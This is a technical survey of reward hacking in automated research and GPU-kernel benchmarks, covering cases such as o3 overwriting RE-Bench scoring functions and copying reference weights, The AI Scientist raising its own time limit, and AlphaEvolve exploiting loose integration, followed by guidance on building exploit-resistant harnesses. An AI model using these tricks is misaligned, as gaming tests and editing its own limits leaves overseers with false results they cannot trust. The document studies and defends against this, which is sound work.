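- Each judge had a balanced set of 30 kernels, so guessing would score about 50%. With only 30 cases, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.
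- The researchers tuned the prompts on these sets, which tends to inflate the score. They report that the prompts also worked on about 20 new kernels.
- The judges look for ordinary mistakes. A kernel that exploits the harness may compile, use memory properly and return the right numbers.

The proportion of bad kernels in the set matters most. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on both good and bad kernels, and 5% of kernels are bad. It will flag 4% of all kernels correctly and 19% wrongly, so about five out of six flags are false. Lange and colleagues avoided this problem by using the judges only to choose which kernels to test first on a GPU. Using them this way raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% for forward passes.

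### Why the published rates can't be compared

| Source | Counted as an exploit | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shetty and Jain | Hacks, including those that failed the tests | Attempts on GSO | 30% |
| Shetty and Jain | Hacks that passed the tests | Attempts on GSO | 18% |
| *SOL-ExecBench* | Exploits, including lower precision | Agents' submissions | 14.5% |
| Hari and colleagues | Gaming and library-only programs | Attempts by GPT-5.2 in one configuration | 13% |
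| Gabor and colleagues | Answers written into the program | Claude Code's solutions | 3.9% |
| Baslak and colleagues | Hacked submissions, before KernelGuard | Competition entries by people and agents | 3.45% |
| CAISI | Code that passed the tests without fixing the bug | Tasks attempted by o4-mini | 1.0% |

The definition of cheating alone can change a rate severalfold, so this table doesn't show that agents cheat 30 times as often on GSO as on SWE-bench Verified. In *EVILGENIE*, GPT-5 classified 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's programs as reward hacks, but the figure is 25.3% if rules of thumb also count as reward hacks. CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood it, so a vague task description leads to more behavior being counted as cheating.

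Exploit counts also depend on whether the unit is a submission or a task. An agent that finds one exploit and resubmits it 30 times adds 30 to a count of submissions but only one to a count of tasks. Benchmarks also differ in the opportunities they give agents to exploit them. Agents in *EVILGENIE* could edit the tests, while GSO's tasks reward speed.

Finally, the detector's errors become part of the rate. The share that a detector flags is hs + (1 − h)f. If 1% of programs are exploits, a judge with METR's error rates would flag 5.4% of programs, and one with the *EVILGENIE* error rates would flag 1.8%. Anyone who knows s and f can work backward to the true share,

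h = (share flagged − f) / (s − f),

but this requires a sample in which people have also checked programs that the detector did not flag.

### An order of inspection

Someone with only an hour should spend it on the three largest speedups, comparing each with the hardware limit and then reading its code. With a day or more, this order finds the most for the effort:

1. **Rank the results by speedup.** The largest ones determine the headline and are the most likely to be exploits.
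2. **Scan every program with rules.** Look for new streams, replaced functions, saved outputs, conversions to lower precision, calls to the reference operation and long encoded strings. Set aside any program whose source is incomplete.
3. **Profile the top results.** Check that the program's own kernels run in every timed repetition, and that they account for the work.
4. **Ask two different models to review the code.** Give them the reference, the rules of the task and the amount of computation it should need, and ask them to point to specific lines.
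5. **Read the code of the top ten, of everything that a rule or model flagged, and of a random sample of the rest.** If 30 randomly chosen programs turn out to be clean, up to about 10% of the unflagged programs could still be exploits.
6. **Trace each exploit back through the transcripts.** Find the first attempt that contains it, then recheck every later program that built on that attempt, including those on other tasks.

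## False gains in mathematics, machine-learning research and evolved programs

Flawed evaluation code produced false gains long before AI systems wrote GPU kernels. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from researchers who evolve programs and designs by copying, varying and selecting candidates. The scores were counts of passed tests, simulated forces or game results, and some candidates scored well by exploiting flaws in the code that computed them. Such false gains are easiest to rule out in mathematics, where a separate program can often check an answer exactly, and harder to rule out in machine-learning research, where the score is often noisy or comes from another model.

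### Programs that evolved around their tests

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a broken sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

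In another repair experiment, programs scored well if their output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted the files, and the test gave full marks when they were missing. The deletion also gave other programs perfect scores, so someone who read only the code of a top-scoring program might have found no exploit in it. The researchers noticed the problem because the programs were clearly still broken.

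In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favored gentle braking. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspect the simulator. The evolved software produced a force too large for the simulator's number format. The stored value sometimes rolled over to zero, which gave the worst possible landing the best score. In a format that holds whole numbers up to 65,535, for example, a force of 65,536 becomes 0.

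A flaw in the test data can have the same effect. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks scored very well with almost no connections, while ignoring most of what they sensed. The experiment always presented food and poison in alternation, so a network could score well by switching between eating and not eating. Randomizing the order solved the problem. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of flaw leakage, meaning that the test contains information that a real user's data would not. An easy control is to hide the input and run the test again, because a network that still scores well is not using the input.

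In all of these cases, the researchers caught the false result themselves, usually because it was too good or came too easily.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that automates machine-learning research. The system proposes an idea, writes and runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it with a language model. It then adds the paper and the review to an archive, which it draws on for its next ideas. Sakana AI developed the system with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia.

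The developers gave the system two hours to run its code. In one case the experiments took too long, and the system raised the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another, it added a command that made its script relaunch itself repeatedly until it crashed. The developers describe both cases in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection. They found these edits easy to spot and patch, and they don't connect them with any false finding.

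A changed time limit could still produce a false gain. Most training methods give better results with more computing time. If a new method gets four hours and the baseline got two, the new method may score higher for that reason alone. A claim that one training method beats another should therefore include the computing time each used.

The system's other score, a reviewer's opinion, is a weak check on such errors. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that one of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, but acknowledges that the system doesn't consistently produce papers of workshop standard. Peer reviewers usually judge the written paper without rerunning the experiments, so acceptance is little evidence that a reported gain is real.

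### METR's research-engineering tasks

In tests METR described in June 2025, models tampered with the scoring much more directly. On one task in RE-Bench, METR's suite of AI research problems, OpenAI's o3 eventually hacked the score in every run.

This was probably the task of speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model, meaning that it trains an existing model further. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* gives the hacking rate there as almost 100% and explains the flaw:

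1. The evaluation runs the submitted script and measures the time.
2. It compares the resulting weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, with those from the original script.
3. It accepts the weights if they match within a tolerance.

A script can skip the training and still pass by copying the original weights. As in Sakana's kernel case, the candidate had access to the correct answer, and the test could not detect whether it had copied that answer or computed it.

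In another RE-Bench task, o3 had to write a program that uses a language model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust, scored by the share of problems solved. o3 replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program for every problem. The replacement failed at first because the scoring script needed a different type of function. o3 found and fixed the error, and the program then printed an accuracy of 1.0. On kernel tasks, o3 used similar methods to stop the timer from waiting for the GPU and to make the equality test always succeed.

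Some attempted exploits can't raise the score. In the Rust task, models often tried to read contest answers that weren't on the computer. METR counted this as reward hacking because the models may have learned the habit from successful hacks in training. It excluded another task, in which models used forbidden PyTorch operations, because the models might have forgotten the rule.

On RE-Bench, METR's evaluators first inspected unusually high scores. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where those scores had turned out to be hacks. This revealed far more cases than the high scores alone, because many attempts at hacking had failed. High scores were no help on HCAST, the suite of software tasks where the hacking rate was 0.7%, because many of its tasks are pass or fail and a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest solution. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious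 runs and people reviewed them.

The evaluators compared the two methods on older runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two hacks, the model found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from this kind of overlap. If the methods work independently, the estimated total is

(hacks found by method A × hacks found by method B) / hacks found by both = (3 × 4) / 2 = 6.

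The two methods together found five hacks, so they probably missed about one. But this estimate rests on very few cases, and both methods are likely to miss subtle hacks, so the true total is probably higher than six.

As far as METR could tell, no false result was published as a gain in capability. METR excludes successful hacks from the scores it reports but warns that it may miss some.

Adding instructions to the prompt did little to stop o3 from hacking the fine-tuning task. The evaluators tested four different instructions, running each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and it still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about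 46% to 88%. The model may also have recognized the scenario as artificial.

### Checks that a candidate can influence

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a more ambitious research system, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents, picks some as parents, lets them modify themselves and tests the results. The agents can't change the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents.

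That protects the selection rules, but selection also depends on evidence about what each agent did. Suppose a test of honesty compares an agent's statements with a log of the tools it ran. If the agent's own code writes the log, the agent can raise its honesty score by changing the log while still making false statements. The log has to come from a program the agent can't modify.

Even very simple programs can defeat a check on their own behavior. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. The population got faster anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognize them and stop copying during the test.

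Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs evolved to use their faster method only some of the time. A program that used it half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and, if it passed, copied itself faster afterward. Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring copying speed in the main population and comparing each program with its ancestors.

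If the evaluator is a language model, text in a candidate can influence its judgment. Dharna and colleagues describe this happening in ACES, a system that writes programming puzzles and tries to cover all 1,024 combinations of ten skills. One model writes a puzzle, and another reads it and lists the skills it requires. In an experiment that started from only three puzzles, the writing model began adding comments that listed impressive skills above simple, unrelated code. The second model repeated the list, so the system recorded puzzles for most of the combinations. The developers fixed this by removing the comments before the second model saw the code.

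A search can also exploit errors in a scoring model without producing any false statement. Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. At first, it scored each prompt by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier labeled safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compares answers, which was harder to exploit.

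### Success in a simulated world

In machine learning, the evaluator is often a game or a simulator. A system named Motif reached an unprecedented 40% success rate on a task in the game NetHack that requires the player to find a character, the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. The researchers found that the agent never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen looked like a random one. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted this as success because it checked only what was on the screen.

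Earlier systems had not found this exploit. The researchers suspect that Motif explored the game more thoroughly because a language model guided its training. An evaluation that worked for weaker systems may therefore fail for a stronger one.

Testing a result in a different environment can expose this kind of failure. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, which doesn't work in the real game. The real game runs more slowly, but testing the best agent in it takes only a few rounds.

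### Exact answers and inexact programs

Mathematical searches seem safer because many answers are easy to check. FunSearch, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, looked for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid where each coordinate has three possible values. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can check for every pair that the third point is missing. For 500 points, this takes 124,750 quick checks and no rounding. FunSearch's best result led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow as coordinates are added.

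Alex Novikov, one of the developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search still found ways to attack its evaluation code. Some programs changed their input or global variables shared with the evaluator. Others returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or vectors whose entries were all identical. One program found the correct answer in memory and replaced it with one that was easier to match.

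Checking the finished answer with a separate program defeats all of these tricks. A cap set is a list of points, which anyone can copy to another computer and check there. A kernel is harder to separate from its evaluation because its value depends on how it runs.

### AlphaEvolve and numerical integration

Exact checks are harder for problems about functions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loose evaluators instead of finding genuine solutions.

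It happened on the very first problem they tried, which asks how well a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. For a function f, the score is

min over t from 0 to 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

A known function scores about 0.37, and mathematicians have proved that no function can score above 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function whose estimated score was above 0.411.

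Numerical integration estimates the area under a curve from a limited number of points. A program might use the ten points 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If a function equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else, its area is zero, but the program estimates 1. The program will also miss a tall, narrow spike between two points. In the formula above, missing part of the area in the denominator raises the score. Three decades earlier, Karl Sims's simulated swimming creatures had exploited similar integration errors by twitching small body parts to gain physically unrealistic speed.

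The mathematicians recognized the scores as impossible and claimed no record. They write that they would now allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. This works because the integrals become finite sums. If the steps have width h and heights a₁, a₂ and so on, then the area of a non-negative function is exactly h times the sum of the heights. The overlap at a shift of k steps is

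h × (a₁a₁₊ₖ + a₂a₂₊ₖ + …).

The overlap changes linearly between two such shifts. If a whole number of steps fits into the range from 0 to 1, the minimum must therefore occur at one of the shifts the program has calculated.

AlphaEvolve used step functions to improve a related bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032, where lower is better. A theorem shows that the value cannot be below 1.28, so any lower score would have been an obvious error. But an error of less than half a percent could have produced the whole improvement, and only an accurate evaluator can rule that out.

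### Errors that favor the candidate

Another problem asks for a polynomial with coefficients of 1 and −1 whose smallest absolute value on the unit circle is as large as possible. Georgiev and colleagues calculated the absolute value at many points on the circle and took the smallest. The true minimum may lie between two of these points, so any error in the estimate, apart from rounding, makes the polynomial look better than it is.

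For example, the polynomial 1 + z has absolute values of 2, 1 and 1 at three evenly spaced points on the unit circle, starting from z = 1. The estimated minimum is therefore 1, but the true minimum is 0, at z = −1. A search that tries many polynomials will favor those whose low values fall between the sampled points, so the mathematicians rechecked the finished polynomials with more points.

Sampling was much safer in the search for a counterexample to Schmeisser's conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose roots all lie in the unit disk. It says that every point of the smallest convex shape containing the roots is within distance 1 of a critical point, where the polynomial's derivative is zero. The evaluation program tested selected points of this shape. A single point farther away would disprove the conjecture, so testing too few points could miss a counterexample but not produce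 a false one. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample. Where there is a choice, an evaluator should be designed so that its errors can only hide a real success, not create a false one.

### Rational arithmetic

Rounding can create a loophole even when the formula is right. In one AlphaEvolve problem, the goal is to find a function that stops changing sign as early as possible. The candidate is a polynomial multiplied by a bell-shaped curve that is always positive, so the candidate's sign depends only on the polynomial.

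Consider

p(u) = u² − 10u + 25 − 10⁻²⁰ = (u − 5)² − 10⁻²⁰.

This polynomial is negative between 5 − 10⁻¹⁰ and 5 + 10⁻¹⁰. Standard floating-point numbers keep about 16 digits, so a computer stores 25 − 10⁻²⁰ as 25. The polynomial then looks like a perfect square, which is never negative, and the evaluator misses the last two sign changes. Rational arithmetic stores every number as an exact fraction, so it detects both sign changes. Polynomials that barely touch zero are common in this problem because good solutions have many double roots.

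Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator using floating-point numbers with a slower, more reliable one using rational arithmetic. For a related sphere-packing problem, they needed extended precision and rational arithmetic to define the evaluator at all. A practical compromise is to run the fast version during the search and the exact version on every candidate that would set a record.

Even an exact result can be mistaken for a record if it is compared with an outdated baseline. The original AlphaEvolve report gave a correct bound of 0.3521 on this sign-change problem, slightly better than an older bound of 0.353, but other mathematicians had already reached 0.32831. AlphaEvolve later achieved 0.321591, which is still weaker than an unpublished result of 0.3102.

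### Near-solutions and proofs

A small numerical error doesn't prove that an exact solution exists. The equation x² + 10⁻⁹ = 0 has no real solution, yet x = 0 satisfies it with an error of 10⁻⁹. A program that accepts errors below 10⁻⁸ would accept x = 0 as a solution.

AlphaEvolve's results on spherical designs have this limitation. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to some degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted sets with an error below 10⁻⁸, and some of them use fewer points than the best designs in the literature. The researchers call these sets high-precision candidates. The candidates are probably good, but the researchers leave the proof that exact designs exist nearby to future work.

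They took the extra step for the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. If the computed overlap is below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument can turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

Checking examples isn't enough to establish a general formula, so the team used several AI systems in turn. AlphaEvolve proposed a family of Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) in three-dimensional space over a finite field. Google's Deep Think then derived a formula for their size and a proof of it. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several prime numbers, and AlphaProof translated the proof into the language Lean so that a computer could check it. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult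 for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

After a computer checks a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, as they do with verified kernels. The claim "every prime number divisible by 4 is less than 10" is true, because there are no such primes. If somebody accidentally adds contradictory conditions to a theorem, a system can prove it just as easily.

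### Gains that disappear at larger sizes

A correct construction can also give the wrong impression. The goal in the sum-product problem is to find a set of N numbers with as few different sums and as few different products as possible. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums and 9 different products, so the larger count is 9. In arithmetic modulo a large prime, the best known constructions have a larger count of about N^1.5.

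AlphaEvolve found sets with a slightly lower count for primes near a billion, where N is about 31,600. This looked like an improvement on the exponent 1.5. An analysis by Deep Think, followed by the mathematicians' own, showed that the advantage depended on N being small. They compare the construction with an older one whose count grows like

N^(2 − c/log log N),

for some constant c. Suppose that c is 1.2. The exponent is then 1.49 at N = 31,600 but 1.78 at N = 10¹⁰⁰. In this example the exponent passes 1.5 at about N = 61,000, so a test with somewhat larger sets would expose the problem. But log log N grows very slowly. If c were 2, the exponent would stay below 1.5 until N reached about 5 × 10²³, far more numbers than any computer could test.

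Georgiev and colleagues therefore published the case as a warning rather than a new bound. The evaluator had counted correctly, but it would have been wrong to treat a result at one size as evidence for all sizes. Similarly, a kernel can be fast only for the shape used in the benchmark.

### Surprising results that were real

A result that breaks an expected limit deserves suspicion, but sometimes the limit is wrong. In another AlphaEvolve experiment, the mathematicians thought they knew the full range of valid constants in an inequality about polynomials whose roots add up to zero. They asked the system to confirm it by finding counterexamples to every constant outside the range, but it couldn't find them all. For polynomials of degree 5, the search suggested that the smallest valid constant of one kind was about 0.543, not 0.6 as they had expected.

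The mathematicians' estimate was best possible only if five nonzero real numbers of equal absolute value could sum to zero, which is impossible for an odd number of them. A failed search for counterexamples doesn't prove an inequality, but the mathematician Tang later proved the inequalities that the search had suggested.

The physicist Mario Krenn had a similar experience with a program that designs quantum-optics experiments. He gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, and assumed it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, it had found a way to reach ten. Krenn understood the result only after discussing it for several days with his adviser, Anton Zeilinger. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that uses uncertainty about which crystal the photons came from. Dharna and colleagues report that the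 idea has since led to several new discoveries, some of which other groups have observed in experiments.

In both cases the researchers had only assumed the limit. The bound of 0.411 in the overlap problem, however, has been proved, so a score above it had to be an error.

### Exact checks and noisy scores

How far to trust an automated discovery depends mostly on whether someone else can check it without the original evaluation code. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) applies this idea in a benchmark of problems that are hard to solve but whose answers a deterministic program can check. A deterministic program always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but that verdict can be wrong. For example, a program that estimates an integral from a fixed set of points will repeat any error those points cause.

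The best evidence that a gain is real comes from checking it with a second, exact method. AlphaEvolve looked for ways to split the product 1 × 2 × … × N into N factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible, and beat an existing program for 20 values of N. Other researchers later calculated the true optimum for each value. AlphaEvolve had reached it in ten cases and come close in the others. It had never exceeded the optimum, as one would expect if all 20 gains were real.

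Machine-learning research rarely has such a check. Suppose that 200 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each one on 1,000 examples. The standard error of each measurement is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the best of the 200 will score about 83.5% on average, an apparent gain of 3.5 points even though no model is better than any other. In practice, similar models tend to fail on the same examples, which reduces the effect. Random seeds, the starting values for the random choices in training, also add to the apparent gain. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 20 seeds will be about 0.9 points above the average.

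Testing the winner once on 1,000 new examples removes this selection effect, so its expected score falls back to 80%. Retraining it with several new seeds and reporting the average removes the effect of picking a lucky seed. Neither step corrects for a leak that the new examples share with the old ones.

| Type of result | Strongest practical check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Set of points or numbers | Exact recalculation by a separate program | An overlooked earlier record |
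| Function or near-solution | Exact sums or a proven error limit | A conclusion about larger sizes |
| Computer-checked proof | Proof checker, plus experts who read the statement | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| More accurate model | New test data and several new seeds | Leakage that affects both data sets |
| Success in a simulator | Trial in the real system | Conditions that the trial doesn't cover |

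If the people who ran the search publish the object, anyone can run the first check in the table in seconds without having to trust them. Georgiev and colleagues put many of their constructions in a public repository. Even if a machine-learning team publishes its model, training code and every score from the search, outsiders may need expensive hardware to repeat the training and new data to test the result.

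## Building an evaluation that is hard to exploit

Measuring a kernel's speed requires a harness, and most of the kernel exploits described so far would fail in one that follows a few rules. Each rule has a drawback: most add computing time, and some cause legitimate kernels to fail.

### Keep the candidate away from the answer and the clock

The most valuable rule is to run each candidate in its own process, a running program with its own memory. A second process, the controller, holds the reference outputs, the secret test inputs and a clock. The candidate can't copy the reference outputs because they are never in its memory, and it can't replace the comparison function because that runs in the controller.

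*SOL-ExecBench* provides most of the isolation needed. It compiles and runs each submission in its own process, with a five-minute limit, and computes the reference outputs separately. But it sends those outputs to the submission's process, where the submitted code could search for them. Sending the submission's output to the controller instead is safer. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in BF16, that means copying 34 megabytes, which takes about a millisecond.

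The baseline needs its own process too, because a candidate can raise its speedup by slowing the baseline down. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, an attacking agent searched Python's memory for the reference program and made it do extra matrix multiplications before every timed call. The evaluation recorded a speedup of 93,862x. A less obvious trick is to turn on TF32 while the candidate runs and turn it off afterward, so the baseline runs at full precision. According to the same paper, at least nine of ten sampled Level 1 results in CUDA Agent's public archive fit this pattern.

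The precise GPU timer has to stay in the candidate's process because it places its markers in that process's queue of work. The controller's clock therefore provides a second, coarser measurement. If that clock is accurate to 0.1 milliseconds, a candidate that tampers with the precise timer can hide only about 5% of the running time of a 2-millisecond kernel, but it could hide the entire running time of a 10-microsecond task.

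### Fill the output with junk and hide some tests

Before each run, the harness should fill the output memory with values that can't be correct. NaN works well because it fails every ordinary comparison, whereas zeros can pass on tasks with tiny outputs. Integer formats have no NaN, so they need an extreme value. The harness should also supply the output buffer, because a candidate that allocates its own may get a different block of memory. Developers then have to write every candidate for that interface. The harness fills the memory before the timer starts, which takes about 0.01 milliseconds for the matrix above.

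A search improves whatever the tests measure, so some tests should be hidden from it. The controller generates inputs from an unpredictable seed and keeps some shapes and value ranges secret. Most tasks in *SOL-ExecBench* have 16 sets of dimensions, with batch sizes from 1 to 64 and sequence lengths from 128 to 8,192. Testing 16 shapes takes many times as long as testing one, and it penalizes a kernel that excels at only one shape. If users need only that shape, it makes more sense to fix the shape and vary the values.

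Hidden tests also become less reliable the more they are used to select candidates, because each selection gives the search a little information about them. Developers should therefore keep a final set of tests that they use only once, just before announcing a result.

### Control the order, the clock speed and the cache

Interleaving runs of the baseline and the candidate in random order, as CUDA-L1 does, spreads the effects of heat and background activity over both. It also requires timing the baseline again for every candidate, which roughly doubles the measurement time if the two are about equally fast.

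*SOL-ExecBench* locks its B200 chips at 1,500 MHz and clears the cache before each timed run by overwriting 256 megabytes, which adds only about 0.03 milliseconds per run. It does ten warm-up runs and 50 timed runs, and repeats the measurement three times. Locking the clock makes results repeatable, but it can distort a comparison, because a lower clock speed slows arithmetic more than memory traffic. For example, a compute-bound baseline might take 2 milliseconds at 1,500 MHz and 1.6 at 1,875 MHz, while a memory-bound candidate takes 1 millisecond at both. The speedup would then be 2 at the locked speed and 1.6 at the higher one. The final measurement should therefore include a run at the chip's normal settings.

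NVIDIA also bans extra streams in this harness, so submissions may be unable to reproduce everything that a compiled baseline does. NVIDIA accepts this limitation because large-language-model kernels usually gain little from extra streams.

### Rerun outliers and quarantine suspects

A result that beats the hardware limit or more than doubles the previous best needs a second measurement on another machine. That machine should run a different software version and, if possible, a harness that someone else wrote. Such results are rare enough that remeasuring them adds little work.

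The candidate should stay out of the archive that supplies examples to later rounds until the second measurement is done. NVIDIA's kernel search works this way. Several agents work on a task independently, and the next group can build only on those solutions that compile, match the reference and pass the exploit checks. A quarantine will hold back some good ideas by mistake, so someone should review the held candidates from time to time.

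### The procedure in pseudocode

In this version, C marks a step in the controller and W a step in the worker, the process that runs one program.

```
evaluate(candidate, baseline, task):
  for shape in public_shapes + hidden_shapes:
    repeat 60 times:                       # the first 10 are warm-up
      for program in random_order(candidate, baseline):
        C: x = random_inputs(shape, secret_seed)
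        W: load x; fill out with NaN; overwrite the cache
        C: start outer clock
        W: wait for all GPU work; record start event
        W: program(x, out)
        W: wait for all GPU work; record end event
        C: fetch out; stop outer clock
        C: if out does not match reference(x): return REJECT
        C: if outer time - usual overhead > event time + 0.1 ms:
               return SUSPECT
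        C: save both times
    C: if median(candidate times) < hardware_limit(shape):
           return SUSPECT
  C: if the speedup is an outlier and a second machine disagrees:
         return SUSPECT
  C: return ACCEPT and all the times

search loop:
  if evaluate(...) is ACCEPT: add the candidate to the archive
  otherwise: move it to a quarantine that no model reads
```

Checking the output of every timed run takes the most compute of any step, since each run needs new inputs and a new reference result. A developer with thousands of candidates could check a random tenth of the runs during the search and every run for the finalists.

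### A do-nothing kernel, step by step

Consider a kernel that accepts two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and returns immediately. In the harness that Sakana used, a kernel like this could pass by returning a leftover answer. Here it fails:

1. The controller draws two new matrices and sends them to the worker. The reference has never run in that process, so its memory holds no answer to these inputs.
2. The worker fills all 16.8 million places in the output with NaN.
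3. The kernel returns without writing anything, and the events show a few microseconds. If PyTorch needs 0.2 milliseconds, that would be a speedup of about 40.
4. The controller fetches the output and compares it with the reference. Every comparison fails, so the procedure returns REJECT during the first warm-up run and never calculates a speedup.
5. The search loop quarantines the code, and no later prompt includes it.

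Suppose a programming mistake leaves zeros in the buffer instead of NaN. On the enlarged softmax task in KernelBench v0.1, zeros fall within the tolerance. But the task requires moving about 12.9 gigabytes, which takes an H100 at least 3.8 milliseconds, so a candidate timed at a few microseconds is suspect.

A candidate might also disable the NaN step, which runs in the same process as the candidate, and return its previous answer. That answer was computed for different inputs, so it fails too, unless the task has the same answer for every input. The procedure therefore works only on tasks that have passed the filters for constant outputs. It also can't detect a kernel that reduces precision but stays within the tolerance, so someone still has to read the code to find one.

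### Attacking the evaluation on purpose

Developers can look for the remaining weaknesses by having a model attack the harness. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, a study from June 2026, began by measuring how common such weaknesses are. The researchers took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a computer's command line, for example to configure a server. They gave three models the task description, but not the tests' source code, and told them to pass the tests without solving the task. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

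A model judge decided which passing attempts were exploits, and the researchers found no false positives in the 49 task environments they checked by hand. The 16% is the share of tasks vulnerable to a model that is trying to cheat, not how often models cheat when nobody asks them to.

One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The agents got around it by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a fake display process, or replacing the program that lists the resolutions with a script that prints the expected ones. Blocking any one of these workarounds would have left the other two available.

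The researchers therefore alternate attack and repair:

1. A hacker agent gets up to three attempts to pass the tests without solving the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer agent reads the log of the attack and changes the tests to block it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the change and gives the fixer the error log.
4. The loop repeats up to ten times, or stops when the hacker fails three times in a row.

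Two additions make the loop more thorough. The hacker can read the tests' source code, which helps a weak model find exploits that a stronger one might discover later. Fixers can also share general repairs, because all KernelBench tasks use the same harness. The final harness for one matrix-multiplication task contained repairs made for 13 other tasks.

Gemini 3 Flash served as both the hacker and the fixer, and the researchers tested the result with stronger models. Some attacks started from a description of a publicly known exploit, and others started without a hint.

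| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, no hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 65% |

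The KernelBench results are weaker than they look, because the loop's own final harness also rejected every honest kernel. To save time, the researchers had used KernelBench's reference program as the solver. That program never calls the standard PyTorch function for loading custom CUDA code, so no one noticed when the fixers blocked that function. The 98% comes from a later version, in which a model relaxed two of the rules after seeing an honest kernel that failed.

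An attack also counted as successful only if it recorded a speedup of at least 12x. The researchers chose this threshold to exclude some arguably legitimate TF32 kernels, but a false speedup of 5x would then count as a failed attack, even though it could easily rank first in a real search. The test attackers got no feedback from the harness, whereas a search loop gets a score after every attempt and can use it to learn to bypass a defense step by step.

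### Does patching converge?

In the same study, repairs did not reliably end the exploits. When the hacker couldn't read the tests and the fixers didn't share repairs, the loop declared the matrix-multiplication task secure after two rounds because the hacker had stopped finding new exploits, yet 52% of attacks based on known exploits still worked. With access to the source code, the hacker was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, although every test attack had failed since the eighth.

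Repairs can also make an evaluation worse. On Terminal Bench, fixers working with a hacker that couldn't read the tests raised the success rate of known exploits from 43% to 51%, counting only attacks that a model judge confirmed. The researchers suggest that the repairs added more system commands for attackers to hijack. Better tests can't repair some other tasks. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

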